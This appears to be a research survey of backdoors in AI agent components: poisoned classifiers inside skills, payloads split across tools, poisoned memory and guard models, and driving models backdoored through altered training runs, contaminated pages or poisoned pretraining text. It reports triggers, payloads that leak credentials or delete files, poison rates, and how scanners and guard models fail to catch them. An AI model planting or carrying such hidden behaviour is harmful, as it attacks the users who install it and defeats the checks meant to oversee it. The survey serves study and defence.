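# Backdoors and split payloads in AI agent components, and why checks on single steps miss them

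## What are a backdoor, an agent skill and a per-step check?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool can be a web search, a database query or a command on the user's own computer. Most people who set up an agent use some parts made by others, such as a model trained further for coding or a package that lets the agent handle spreadsheets. An attacker can publish such a part with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a secret condition. Anyone who tests the part without meeting that condition will find that it works as advertised.

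Ordinary software has long had the same problem with tampered libraries. Agents complicate it because some of their parts are files of numbers, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code, and because agents act on what those parts produce, often with nobody watching each step.

### One run, step by step

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel et al., 2026), a study of backdoored coding agents, describes an agent as a loop with three parts: a model, a harness and an executor. The harness is the program around the model. It assembles the context, which is all of the model's input: standing instructions, tool descriptions and the history of the run. The model then produces either a message to the user, which ends the run, or a tool call, which gives a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The executor carries out the call, and the harness adds the call and its result to the context.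 If cₖ is the context at step k, f the model and E the executor, then the tool call is aₖ = f(cₖ), the result is oₖ = E(aₖ), and the next context cₖ₊₁ is cₖ with aₖ and oₖ appended.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduces skills with a package for PDF documents. A run with it goes roughly like this:

1. A user asks the agent to fill in a PDF form. The context holds the standing instructions, the request, and the name and short description of every installed skill.
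2. The description of the PDF skill fits the request, so the model outputs a call that reads the skill's main instruction file.
3. The instructions enter the context. They mention a second file about forms, and the model calls for that one too.
4. The model calls a script from the skill that lists the form's fields. The list comes back as the result.
5. With the list in its context, the model makes the calls that fill in the form and then writes a closing message to the user.

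In step 4, the agent can run the script without loading the script or the PDF into the context, so the model starts code it may never have read. That code runs with the harness's privileges, which Syros and colleagues point out are often the user's own.

### What a skill contains, and who handles it

A skill is an installable package of instructions and scripts, sometimes with a trained model, that gives an agent an ability. The official format, Agent Skills' *Specification*, defines it as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The author may add folders for scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates, as well as any other files, so a skill can include a file of trained weights, the numbers that make up a model. A skill that includes such a file is a model-bearing skill.

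Agents load a skill in stages. At startup, the agent loads the name and description, about 100 tokens (word pieces), into its context. It loads the instructions when it activates the skill, and the remaining files only when a task needs them. An author can list tools that the skill may use without further approval, but this field is experimental, and support for it varies between products.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides a skill's life into creation, distribution, deployment and execution. Creation requires no programming, since the core of a skill is prose. Public registries, which resemble app stores, distribute the skills. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) counted four registries in May 2026, with between 36,000 and 288,000 skills each. The major community marketplaces require no security review before publication. At deployment a user approves the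 skill once, and the approval persists. What a malicious skill can reach during execution depends on the product and how it is set up. On Anthropic's Claude API, a skill runs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code can run the same skill with full local privileges, although it now also offers isolation.

This arrangement is looser than the earlier one for ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI reviewed before listing and whose code ran on the plugin maker's servers instead of the user's machine. Li and colleagues also report that the looser arrangement has already allowed a campaign in July 2026 to reach more than 1.7 million installations and collect login keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines before anyone disrupted it.

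### Backdoor, trigger, payload

A backdoor's trigger is the condition that activates it, and its payload is the harmful action or program it sets off. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of a small model trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker then adds a short phrase to some training examples and changes the answers in those examples to agree with the user. After training, the model agrees with wrong suggestions when the phrase is present and corrects them when it is absent. In an agent, the payload can be a tool call. The harness executes this call like any other, and it can do as much damage as the agent's privileges allow.

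A trigger can take forms other than a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions earlier work in which several short strings, spread over a conversation, together act as the trigger, and other work in which the trigger is further training of the model. A trigger does have to be rare. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that a trigger that appeared often in normal use would worsen the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

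Suppose a tester who knows the trigger sends an agent 100 requests that contain it and 100 that do not.

- The payload runs on 96 of the 100 triggered requests. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload runs, is 96%.
- The agent handles 88 of the 100 ordinary requests correctly. The clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger that the agent handles correctly, is 88%.
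- The payload also runs on one of the ordinary requests. Syros and colleagues call this share the false-trigger rate; here it is 1%.
- The model's training set had 10,000 examples, and the attacker altered or added 300 of them. The poison rate is 3%.

A component's clean accuracy, its accuracy on requests without the trigger, needs to be compared with that of the untampered version. If the component scores 88% and the untampered version scored 89%, the owner has no reason to look further. A tester who does not know the trigger can only try ordinary requests. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including it.

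Vassilev and colleagues describe prompt injection as exploiting the mixing of untrusted text with an application's own instructions. This can happen when an agent opens a web page where an attacker has left commands. A backdoor is already inside the component before the agent reads anything, so a filter on incoming text can at best block the trigger and does not remove the hidden behaviour.

### Where the hidden logic can sit

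The most direct place to put a backdoor is the model that drives the agent. In the scenario Syros and colleagues describe, an attacker trains an openly available model further and publishes the result as an improved version. The attacker has no control over the model after that, so the backdoor has to work on its own in whatever harness the victim uses.

An attack can also leave the model that drives the agent untouched. *BadSkill* (Tie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts the backdoor into a small classifier inside a skill. *SkillTrojan* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses no tampered model at all. It splits the payload into fragments across the code of several tools, which reassemble it during a triggered run.

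Backdoors can also sit outside these three places. *ElasticBack* (2026) describes a skill whose backdoor is a conditional rule written in prose in its instructions. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attacker who talks to the agent until it stores a poisoned note in its long-term memory. The note has no effect until a query contains the trigger.

These studies can use the same measure to mean different things. *SkillTrojan* counts an ordinary request as correct when the agent's database query returns the right result, while Tie and colleagues count it as correct when the skill takes its harmless branch, regardless of the answer's quality. *SkillTrojan* also reports a "poisoning ratio" of 0.2, but this is not a poison rate as defined above, because the attack does not alter the model's training.

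*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test framework from an overlapping team, divides the agent's work into three stages to place such attacks in the agent's loop. Planning produces the next intended action, memory retrieves stored content, and tool use acts on the outside world and brings back a result. The agent writes the product of each stage back into its context or internal state. A poisoned note from memory can therefore change the plan two steps later, even though the attacker never touched the planning stage.

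In this division, a backdoor in the model driving the agent belongs to planning, since that model picks the actions. The classifier inside a skill belongs to tool use, because the agent plans correctly, calls the skill for a good reason, and the harm happens within the call. A payload split among tools also belongs to tool use, but partly to planning, because the *SkillTrojan* attack also changes the skill's instructions so that a triggered run tends to include the necessary tools. The fit is imperfect because *BackdoorAgent* models an attack on the tool stage as a change in what the tool returns, whereas a tampered skill can return the correct result while also doing harm. MemPoison belongs to the memory stage, which includes none of the three main places.

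Feng and colleagues ran seven published attacks through the framework: two on planning, three on memory and two on tools. They tested agents that answer questions, write code, browse the web and drive a simulated car. For the two GPT models, the attacks succeeded on average in 43.58% of triggered cases at the planning stage, 77.97% at the memory stage and 60.28% at the tool stage. The paper's results table lists these numbers as mean attack success rates, so they do not measure how long a trigger survives in a run, although the abstract calls them rates of "trigger persistence". Memory attacks succeeded most often in four of the five model families, the exception being DeepSeek.

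A different choice of attacks could change that ranking, because the planning figure for the GPT models comes from a single attack. The averages also leave out the web agent. The agents often kept doing their job while under attack, and this result depends less on averages. In one case, a memory attack on a coding agent built on the open model Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 88.34% of triggered cases. The agent still completed 75.89% of its tasks in those runs, against 78.45% with no attack, so a user who judges it by whether the code works would hardly notice the attack.

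### Where a defender can look

Someone can inspect an agent and its parts at five points. The last column shows how each applies to the run with the PDF form.

| Point of inspection | What it contains | In the PDF run |
|---|---|---|
| The package before installation | Instructions, scripts, reference files, assets, any weights file | The two instruction files and the script that lists the fields |
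| The weights | Matrices of numbers and, with a trusted base model, the difference from it | The driving model, if its maker has released the weights |
| Each call | The name of one tool and its arguments | The command that starts the script, without the script's code |
| Each output | What one tool returned, or what the model wrote | The list of fields, or the closing message |
| The whole run | Contexts, plans, retrieved memory, calls and results, in order | All five steps together |

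The package is the only one of these that an ordinary user can open in a text editor. Anthropic advises users to install skills from trusted sources, and otherwise to read the bundled files first, paying special attention to dependencies and anything that connects to outside networks. A skill scanner does this inspection automatically. A model-bearing skill also includes a model, stored as a file of numbers, which both users and scanners need another method to inspect.

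Khilar explains that subtracting the base model's weight matrices from the suspect model's gives exactly what the extra training changed. Most of that change serves the model's ordinary task, and the changes that implement the trigger are mixed in with it. The method needs a trusted base model and, in Khilar's version, a handful of harmless fine-tuned models for comparison. Someone who can use a model only through a company's online service can't inspect its weights.

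A per-step check judges one call, output or file without the others. Examples are a rule that blocks certain commands and a filter that reads each tool result. Calls and outputs can be checked only once the agent is running. A whole-run check judges the sequence of steps so far, or the complete run. Both kinds of check can use a guard model, a separate model that labels text or actions as safe or unsafe, but they differ in how much of the run the defender gives the model. Even a complete log can miss a script copying a file or opening a network connection, because the log records what the tools returned and the script's output may not mention those actions. To detect them, a defender also has to monitor the machine.

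*Agent Skill Security* (2026) follows a skill through five stages: admission to a registry, retrieval, selection by the planner, execution, and later evolution. A single inspection before installation cannot cover the last stage, because an author can change a skill after it has passed.

Judging a check also requires its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, because a check that flags everything catches every attack but is useless. This rate depends on whether it is measured per call or per run. If a per-step check wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in nearly 10% of harmless ten-call runs.

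## How does a poisoned classifier inside a skill work?

BadSkill, the attack that Tie and colleagues published in April 2026, hides its backdoor in a classifier bundled with a skill. The attacker writes the skill, trains the classifier and publishes the two as one package.

### From a request to a branch

Suppose a user asks an agent for a short summary of a report, and the agent has a poisoned summarising skill installed.

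1. The agent's model reads the request and picks the skill.
2. A parser in the skill turns the request into named parameters: the text, the desired length and the desired verbosity.
3. The classifier reads these parameters and returns a score between 0 and 1.
4. The skill compares the score with a threshold and takes one of two branches.

If x stands for the parsed parameters, p(x) for the score and τ for the threshold, the rule is:

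- p(x) < τ: the skill writes the summary.
- p(x) ≥ τ: the skill runs the payload.

The attacker wants the score to be high for one combination of parameter values and low for everything else. Such a trigger is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold at once. For parameters a₁ to aₘ and chosen values v₁ to vₘ, it is

Γ(x) = [a₁ = v₁] × [a₂ = v₂] × … × [aₘ = vₘ],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. One mismatch makes the product 0. In the summarising skill, the trigger is one length setting together with one verbosity setting, and either setting alone does nothing. Six of the eight poisoned skills use two parameters. The other two, a unit converter and a tool for spreadsheet files, use three.

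The formula does not appear anywhere in the package. If the attacker had written it as an "if" statement, anyone who opened the script could read the values. The classifier's weights only approximate the formula, so the skill can miss a triggered request or run the payload on an ordinary one.

A filter that looks for strange strings in a request has little to detect, since each value could be a user's normal choice. In Tie and colleagues' tests, triggers that combined two or three parameters worked best, with an average success rate of at least 95% on all three model sizes. With a single condition, the classifier confused the trigger with similar harmless requests, and with four or more, the trigger became too specific to learn well.

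The study has no data on how often real users would choose such a combination, and an attack success rate of 99% doesn't apply to users who never send a triggered request. The attacker designs the skill's interface, so some of the trigger values are preset names that exist only in that skill. Others are legitimate but rare.

### What the training adds

The training examples include ordinary requests, triggered requests and near misses, which resemble a triggered request but differ in at least one required value. The near misses train the classifier to activate only when every required value is present. The training objective rewards correct classification and a wide gap between the scores of triggered and untriggered requests. It gives extra weight to the triggered examples because they are rare.

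Tie and colleagues removed these aims in turn, using the smallest model, to find out which mattered. The full method reached an average attack success rate of 99.0%. Plain classification training, without the other two aims, reached 98.5%, and dropping only the classification term gave 100.0%. The paper also reports 98.9% and 99.2% for the full method on the same model, so the half-point gap between the full method and plain classification training is hardly more than the spread in the full method's own results.

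The paper describes the full method as more stable, citing the unit converter, where it reached 94.6% and plain training reached 89.3%. That skill has only 56 triggered test requests, so the gap is three requests. The special objective therefore added little, and an attacker who can train an ordinary classifier already has most of what the attack requires.

### How often it works, and how often it misfires

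Tie and colleagues tested eight open models from five families, with 494 million to 7.1 billion parameters. They wrote 13 skills, eight with a trigger and five without one as controls, and ran 571 ordinary and 396 triggered requests. Depending on the model, the payload ran on 97.5% to 99.5% of triggered requests, averaged over the eight poisoned skills. Model size made no visible difference. The smallest model and the largest Qwen model both reached 99.2%.

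The test requests were fairly easy for the attack. Only 48 of the 396 triggered requests came from a set with wordings that were not in the classifier's training data. Only 16 of the 571 ordinary requests were near misses, the kind one would expect to cause a false activation first.

The largest drop in clean accuracy in the main results was 4.2 points, for a skill that tidies up notes. The skill has only two branches, so any ordinary request that isn't sent to the harmless branch sets off the payload. The drop is therefore a false-trigger rate of 4.2%, or two of the 48 ordinary requests for that skill. At that rate, a person who tidied notes every working day would run the payload by accident about once a month. In 21 of the 40 pairs of model and skill in the main results, no ordinary request set off the payload.

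A separate series of experiments varied the poison rate from 1% to 20%. At 3%, the attack already succeeded on 91.7% of triggered requests, and the gains levelled off at around 7%, the rate used elsewhere in the paper. For this series, the paper reports only that clean accuracy was above 87%, so the loss could be three times as large as 4.2 points.

BadSkill also argues that a low poison rate makes the poisoned examples less conspicuous. This would matter if the attacker had to slip them into a data set that someone else owned and might review. But in the BadSkill attack, the attacker assembles the whole training set and ships only the finished weights, so nobody else can inspect the examples, whether they make up 3% of the set or 20%. It would be different if an honest skill author trained on data from a dishonest supplier, but the study does not test that case.

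Typing errors weakened the attack more than any other change tested. With the smallest model, average success fell from 98.9% to 88.6% at a 5% error rate and to 80.7% at 10%. Swapping words at the 10% setting only lowered it to 95.4%, as one would expect if the classifier depends on parameter values and not on word order. Typing errors also made the backdoor easier to notice. At the 10% error rate, the unit converter's clean accuracy dropped from 100% to 88.5%, so the payload ran on about six of its 52 ordinary requests. Defenders still can't rely on typing errors, because users may not make them and most triggered requests succeeded even at the highest error rate.

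### How well hidden is it?

The experiments ran in a simulation modelled on OpenClaw, an agent program with a public skill registry called ClawHub. The payload was a harmless marker, a small file containing the time. Tie and colleagues say they evaluated no defence, so their study doesn't measure how often such skills get past a scanner. The attack success rate doesn't measure this either, because it describes what happens after someone has installed the skill.

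The weights hide the condition, but they can't carry out the payload. Code that copies a password file and sends it somewhere, for example, has to be in the package or in something the package loads. A reviewer who reads the scripts could find that code, along with a line that compares a score with a threshold to choose between two branches. The reviewer could not tell which requests trigger the payload, but may not need to know that to reject the skill.

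The classifier is also a little conspicuous. It outputs only a score, so ordinary code in the skill has to produce the summary or the unit conversion. A careful reader might ask why a unit converter comes with a language model of half a billion parameters. A skill that needs a model for its advertised work would not raise that question, but the study includes no such skill.

Automatic scanners probably don't inspect the classifier's weights. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines six skill scanners and describes a malicious skill as acting through two channels, its code and its written instructions. A weights file belongs to neither channel. One of the six scanners applies its rules to each readable file. Another passes the skill's contents to a language model but leaves out whatever exceeds a size limit. Both would have to assess a BadSkill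 package by the code around the classifier, which may be enough when the payload is visible in that code.

In the closest experiment, *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested five public scanners, in their default settings, on 36 skill packages with malicious instructions hidden in teaching images. The best scanner flagged four packages (11.1%). The scanners also raised largely the same alerts on clean versions of the packages, so the hidden instructions may have had little to do with those four detections. This supports the view that scanners check text and code but do little to check other files. These packages are harder to detect than BadSkill's in one respect, because their malicious instructions were only in the images, whereas a BadSkill package still needs harmful code.

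*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) doesn't settle this either, because it compares three scanners on the SKILL.md file alone. As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of any defence on skills that contain a model. Tie and colleagues propose checking where a skill comes from, probing its behaviour before use, and watching for suspicious conditional execution while it runs, but they tested none of these. Checking the source would identify the publisher but wouldn't show whether the publisher is honest, and how well probing works depends on how many requests a tester can send.

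### How many skills carry a model?

Nobody seems to have counted the skills that include learned models. Tie and colleagues write only that some do. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* lists poisoned models inside skills among recent attacks, which is evidence of research interest, not of criminal use. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), which describes a system that writes its own skills, calls skills made of a SKILL.md file alone the dominant pattern in practice, but gives no figure. Yang and colleagues collected 85,130 skills from ClawHub, but analysed the scanners' risk ratings, not the file types.

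ClawHub's publishing rules suggest that the number there is small. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *skill format* accepted only text-based files, which ruled out an ordinary weights file. The current version of OpenClaw's *Skill format* accepts any regular file but limits a package to 50 MB. The smallest BadSkill model has a 1.9 GB weights file, so an attacker could not upload any of the tested skills to ClawHub unchanged. At the same number of bytes per parameter, 50 MB would hold a model of roughly 13 million parameters, but the attack is untested at that size.

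The limit covers only what is in the package. A skill may declare other software it needs, which the user's machine installs separately. If a weights file fits within the limit, ClawHub passes the complete package to its scanners, but its own text analysis covers only files it can decode as text.

A low count on ClawHub would not prove that model-bearing skills are rare elsewhere, because other registries have different rules. According to Yang and colleagues, SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files and runs no scanner, and authors on some registries link to an outside code repository instead of uploading a package.

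### Guard models that were themselves poisoned

Guard models are classifiers too, and far more people depend on them than on the classifiers in skills. A poisoned guard model labels harmful text as safe when the trigger is present. The wrong label is enough to cause harm, because whatever the guard should have stopped goes ahead. The attacker needs no payload code, so a reviewer who reads every script in the system would find nothing wrong.

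The first results came from research on language models that grade other models' answers. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data of a model that judges whether text is toxic. When the trigger was present, the model labeled toxic prompts harmless in 89% of cases according to the paper's abstract, or 82.9% according to its introduction. In one of their settings, the victim downloads weights that the attacker has trained, as does someone who installs a BadSkill package.

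An attacker may not need access to the training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies guards that their owners keep retraining. When someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, another model writes variations of it, and these become new training examples for the guard. The attacker in this study can only submit jailbreaks, but hides instructions to the model that writes the variations in some of them. The resulting examples train the guard to associate a topic the attacker chose with safety.

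Eighteen such submissions were enough to poison up to 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples. Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter guard model, then missed up to 96% of harmful requests that mentioned the topic. For one topic, the poisoned guard missed 87%, compared with 6% for a guard trained on clean data. A paraphrased trigger that never appeared in training worked as well. This trigger condition is much looser than BadSkill's conjunction, which should fail if a single value differs. The same method can also make a guard flag harmless requests of a chosen kind, in some cases all of them.

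Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, consider an insider who can edit the training data. Constitutional classifiers are guard models that Anthropic trains to enforce a written list of prohibited content. The team trained them on sets of about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples. In all three cases, about 32 poisoned examples were enough to install the backdoor, with success close to 100%. In the largest set, 32 examples are about 0.1% of the data. For these classifiers, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so a low poison rate in a large data set does not rule out a working backdoor.

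BadSkill's 3% is high by comparison, but it amounts to about 19 triggered examples per trigger, because the training set has 5,073 examples and eight triggers. Tie and colleagues tested only one training set size, so we can't tell from their data whether the number of triggered examples or their share of the training set determined the outcome.

In experiments by Bowers and colleagues, the backdoor needed 256 poisoned examples instead of 32 when the training data also included near misses, which are harmful examples with an altered trigger and the correct label. Without near misses, a poisoned classifier tended to let through more of certain other attacks, which testers could notice. Adding them often removed this side effect. The team repeated the experiment with near misses on an internal Anthropic classifier, with one training run per setting. The backdoor worked on 67 of 100 test inputs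 after 32 poisoned examples and on all 100 after 128, with little or no loss of resistance to other attacks. The team measured that resistance on fixed test sets and acknowledges that human testers who adapt their attacks might have noticed more.

None of the three studies placed the poisoned guard inside a running agent, so they do not show how much harm it would cause in one. Huang and colleagues tried two defences. The first, a filter on submitted jailbreaks, missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The second replaced the model that writes the variations with one trained to ignore hidden instructions. In an attack that targeted legal questions, this cut false alarms on those questions from 98% to 0%, but they did not try it against the backdoor. Both defences protect the training process, and only the guard's owner can apply them.

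Someone who downloads a finished guard has to examine the model itself. Tong and colleagues report that averaging a poisoned judge's weights with those of another model reduced attack success to nearly zero. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes models trained to label harmful prompts as safe.

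## How are the models that drive agents backdoored?

A backdoor in the model that drives an agent can act in any run, because that model chooses every tool call, whereas a poisoned classifier in a skill can do harm only when the agent uses that skill.

Developers rarely build such a model from nothing. They start from a base model, which its maker has pretrained on a large amount of web text. They collect runs, which are step-by-step records of an agent doing tasks, and fine-tune the base model to imitate the successful ones. Some add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. An attacker can interfere at several points:

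- publish web text that ends up in the pretraining data
- publish a base model that already has a backdoor
- plant instructions in a web page or tool that the agent meets while the developer is collecting runs
- supply the developer with altered runs

Researchers knew much of this in outline by 2024. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Syros and colleagues describe two studies that applied the idea to agents. In *BadAgent*, a trigger in the user's request or in a tool's output led to harmful tool calls. *Watch Out for Your Agents!* added triggers in the agent's own reasoning, and its poisoned agents could misuse a tool and still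 give the expected final answer.

### Altered training runs

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2026) study three threat models: altered runs, a backdoored base model, and a contaminated environment for collecting runs. They use two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent handles customer service by calling tools while another model plays the customer. In WebArena, the agent carries out tasks on websites. The payload is a tool call that sends the attacker's server the customer's details in τ-Bench, or the user's goal in WebArena. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent makes that call with the attacker's address.

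In the first threat model, the attacker poses as a data supplier. A poisoned run contains harmless-looking text, in a tool result or hidden in a web page, and the agent's next action leaks data. The training set for τ-Bench's retail tasks had about 4,000 runs. Forty poisoned runs had no effect, but the attack succeeded 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. The web training set had about 45,000 examples, each a single step. The smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225, and with 454 (1% of the set) the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time.

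According to the paper's abstract, a small number of poisoned runs is enough for a success rate above 80%. Most of the results are well above that, but some are far below. At a poison rate of 5%, the attack succeeded in 99.7% of retail tasks with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but in only 47% with a 3-billion-parameter model. The wording of the trigger also mattered, and a trigger that was harder to notice worked better. On the web tasks, a trigger that resembled ordinary page text reached 98.2% at a 5% poison rate, while a random-looking one of the same length reached 8.4%.

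The poisoned agents could still do their tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of the retail tasks before fine-tuning and 35.4% after fine-tuning on data with 5% poison, so a developer comparing the two would see an improvement. That improvement depends on a payload that doesn't interfere with the task. When Boisvert and colleagues changed the payload to send the web agent to the attacker's site instead, the attack succeeded in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of them, which a user would notice. The payload in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) blends in even better, because the agent reads stored user data from its memory and sends it out in calls that look like ordinary lookups.

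### Pages and tools that contaminate the runs

Many developers now train a smaller model, the student, on recorded runs of a strong model, the teacher, working through websites or tools, instead of paying people to demonstrate tasks. Someone who controls one of those pages or tools can add instructions that tell the teacher to leak data. If the teacher follows them, the leak becomes part of the recorded run and the student learns it as a normal step, without the attacker ever editing the training set directly.

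Boisvert and colleagues tried this on both benchmarks. In the retail data, 200 of the 4,000 examples were poisoned. For the web data, other models first gave each run a goal and threw out runs that made little sense, but 1,242 of the remaining 54,000 examples (2.3%) were still poisoned. After training, the student models leaked data in 100% of retail tasks and 91.7% of web tasks.

The trigger in these tests was the planted instruction itself, so the attack could be seen as ordinary prompt injection. The team found that before the training, the student models followed the same instruction in 17% of retail tasks and 41% of web tasks. The poisoned runs made them far more likely to follow it, but they were already vulnerable. This attack is also easier to filter than the first one, because its trigger is an open command to leak data and not a harmless phrase.

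### What guard models found in the training data

A developer might screen the runs before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guard models on this task. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of poisoned examples that the guard flagged, followed by its false-alarm rate, also in percent.

| Guard model | Altered runs, web | Altered runs, retail | Contaminated pages, web | Contaminated tool, retail |
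|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

None of the guards was much use against altered runs. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the harmless retail examples because customers in them give addresses and card details, which it flags even when no one steals them.

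AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned web examples with no false alarms, a success that doesn't fit the abstract's statement that the safeguards failed. The paper argues that enough poisoned examples would remain for the attack to work. About 380 of the 1,242 web examples would get past AprielGuard, more than the 225 that had some effect in the first threat model. In the retail data, about 158 of 200 would get past GPT-OSS-Safeguard, more than the 100 that gave 97%. This is plausible, but the thresholds come from a different attack with a different trigger. Training a student model on the filtered data would be a better test.

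Guards that monitored the running agent did little better. For student models trained on the contaminated collection, Meta's LlamaFirewall lowered the attack's success rate on the web tasks from 91.7% to 84.6%, while Granite Guardian did not lower it. On the retail tasks, the rate stayed at 100% with either guard.

### Poisoned pretraining text

Altering runs requires some contact with the developer's data, but anyone can publish web pages, and pretraining data comes largely from the web. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. The payload is a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. Since the attacker can rewrite the script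 at any time, the same command can serve many different attacks.

They used two triggers. One is a kind of file path that employees of a targeted company would include in their own requests. The other is a rare string that the attacker has to plant in text the agent reads, such as a chat message attached to an unrelated task. With the 4-billion-parameter model and a poison rate of 0.1%, the main reported success rates are 92.7% for the file path and 10.5% for the planted string.

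These rates count a prompt as a success if the model produced the command in at least one of 32 tries. Per try, the rates are 50.9% for the path and 1.8% for the planted string. Hu and colleagues justify their measure by pointing out that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times, which is fair for the path. For the planted string, if every prompt had a 1.8% chance per try, at least one of 32 tries would succeed for about 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²), but the measured rate is 10.5%. The successes must therefore cluster in a small group of prompts, and repeating the attack helps little for most of the others.

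Larger models were more vulnerable. For the path, the rate of at least one success in 32 tries rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The middle figure is an average of three training runs that ranged from 24% to 84%, so the exact slope is less certain than the trend. On ordinary requests for shell commands, the poisoned models never produced the payload, and their general ability matched that of clean models.

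In a single training run with a poison rate of 0.0005%, or about 2,500 documents, the planted string still worked at least once in 32 tries on about 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%). A run with twenty times as much poison got 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. Both runs show some backdoor effect, because the same tasks without the trigger gave 0%. The team did not test lower poison rates for the path trigger, which would have been the more worrying case.

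A rate of 0.1% amounts to about half a million documents of the same length. Every corpus in this study was the same size, so the results don't show whether an attacker would need 0.1% of a much larger corpus or only the same number of documents. The poisoned documents would be difficult to filter out. Poison that stated the link between trigger and payload in ordinary prose worked much better than poison that imitated an agent's conversations (92.7% against 3.2% for the path), so a filter that looks for suspicious transcripts would miss the more effective kind.

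### Models that arrive with a backdoor

An attacker who publishes a model controls its whole training and doesn't need to keep the poison rate low. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that uses a terminal. When the date in its standing instructions reaches a chosen year, the model does what the user asked but also sends the attacker the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys. Each training conversation had a harmless and a malicious version.

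The payload call appeared in 99.6% of triggered responses, averaged over 21 settings for output randomness, and in 0.7% of untriggered ones. Accuracy on the team's own terminal tasks rose from 45% to 88%, which would give users a good reason to adopt the backdoored model.

Pallakonda and colleagues provide little evidence for their claim that a second stage of training, by reinforcement learning, teaches the model to hide what it does. After the first stage alone, the attack already succeeded 98.1% of the time, and the model's text gave it away in only 0.23% of responses. After the second stage, that rate was 0.16%, a difference of one or two responses over the entire test.

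The team also suggests that a drop in a model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, could be a warning sign. Their model's score fell from 0.81 to 0.57, but it was already 0.59 after the first stage, and they didn't compare it with a model fine-tuned only on clean data. The drop may be an effect of narrow fine-tuning in general, in which case many models without backdoors would show it too. The study covers only one model, one tool and one kind of trigger, uses synthetic conversations, and tests hardly any of the defences it proposes.

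Syros and colleagues tackled a harder case in *Kerkoporta*, where coding agents work through many steps and the trigger appears in a tool's output, such as a file's name or contents. They backdoored two models, of 4 and 9 billion parameters, with three payloads: one deletes the user's working files, one leaks every command the user types, and one lets the attacker connect to the machine.

The attack succeeded 86% to 100% of the time on tasks like those in training. On five software projects the models had never seen, it succeeded 33% to 63% of the time at a poison rate of 25%, and 84% to 95% at 50%. These poison rates are relative to the clean data, but the poisoned share of the final training set is lower because the team added clean copies of the poisoned runs. After further training, the smaller model had a 96.2% success rate on the unseen projects with the command-leaking payload, which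 is the figure in the paper's abstract. False triggers occurred in only one of the twelve main conditions.

The poisoned examples included visible reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. When the team left that reasoning out, the attack's success rate on unseen projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 0.0% for the larger. Someone who reads the model's reasoning therefore has a good chance of seeing the attack mentioned with these backdoors. The model in *Sleeper Cell*, however, almost never mentioned the attack in its responses, although its task was much simpler. *Kerkoporta*'s main experiments include no defence.

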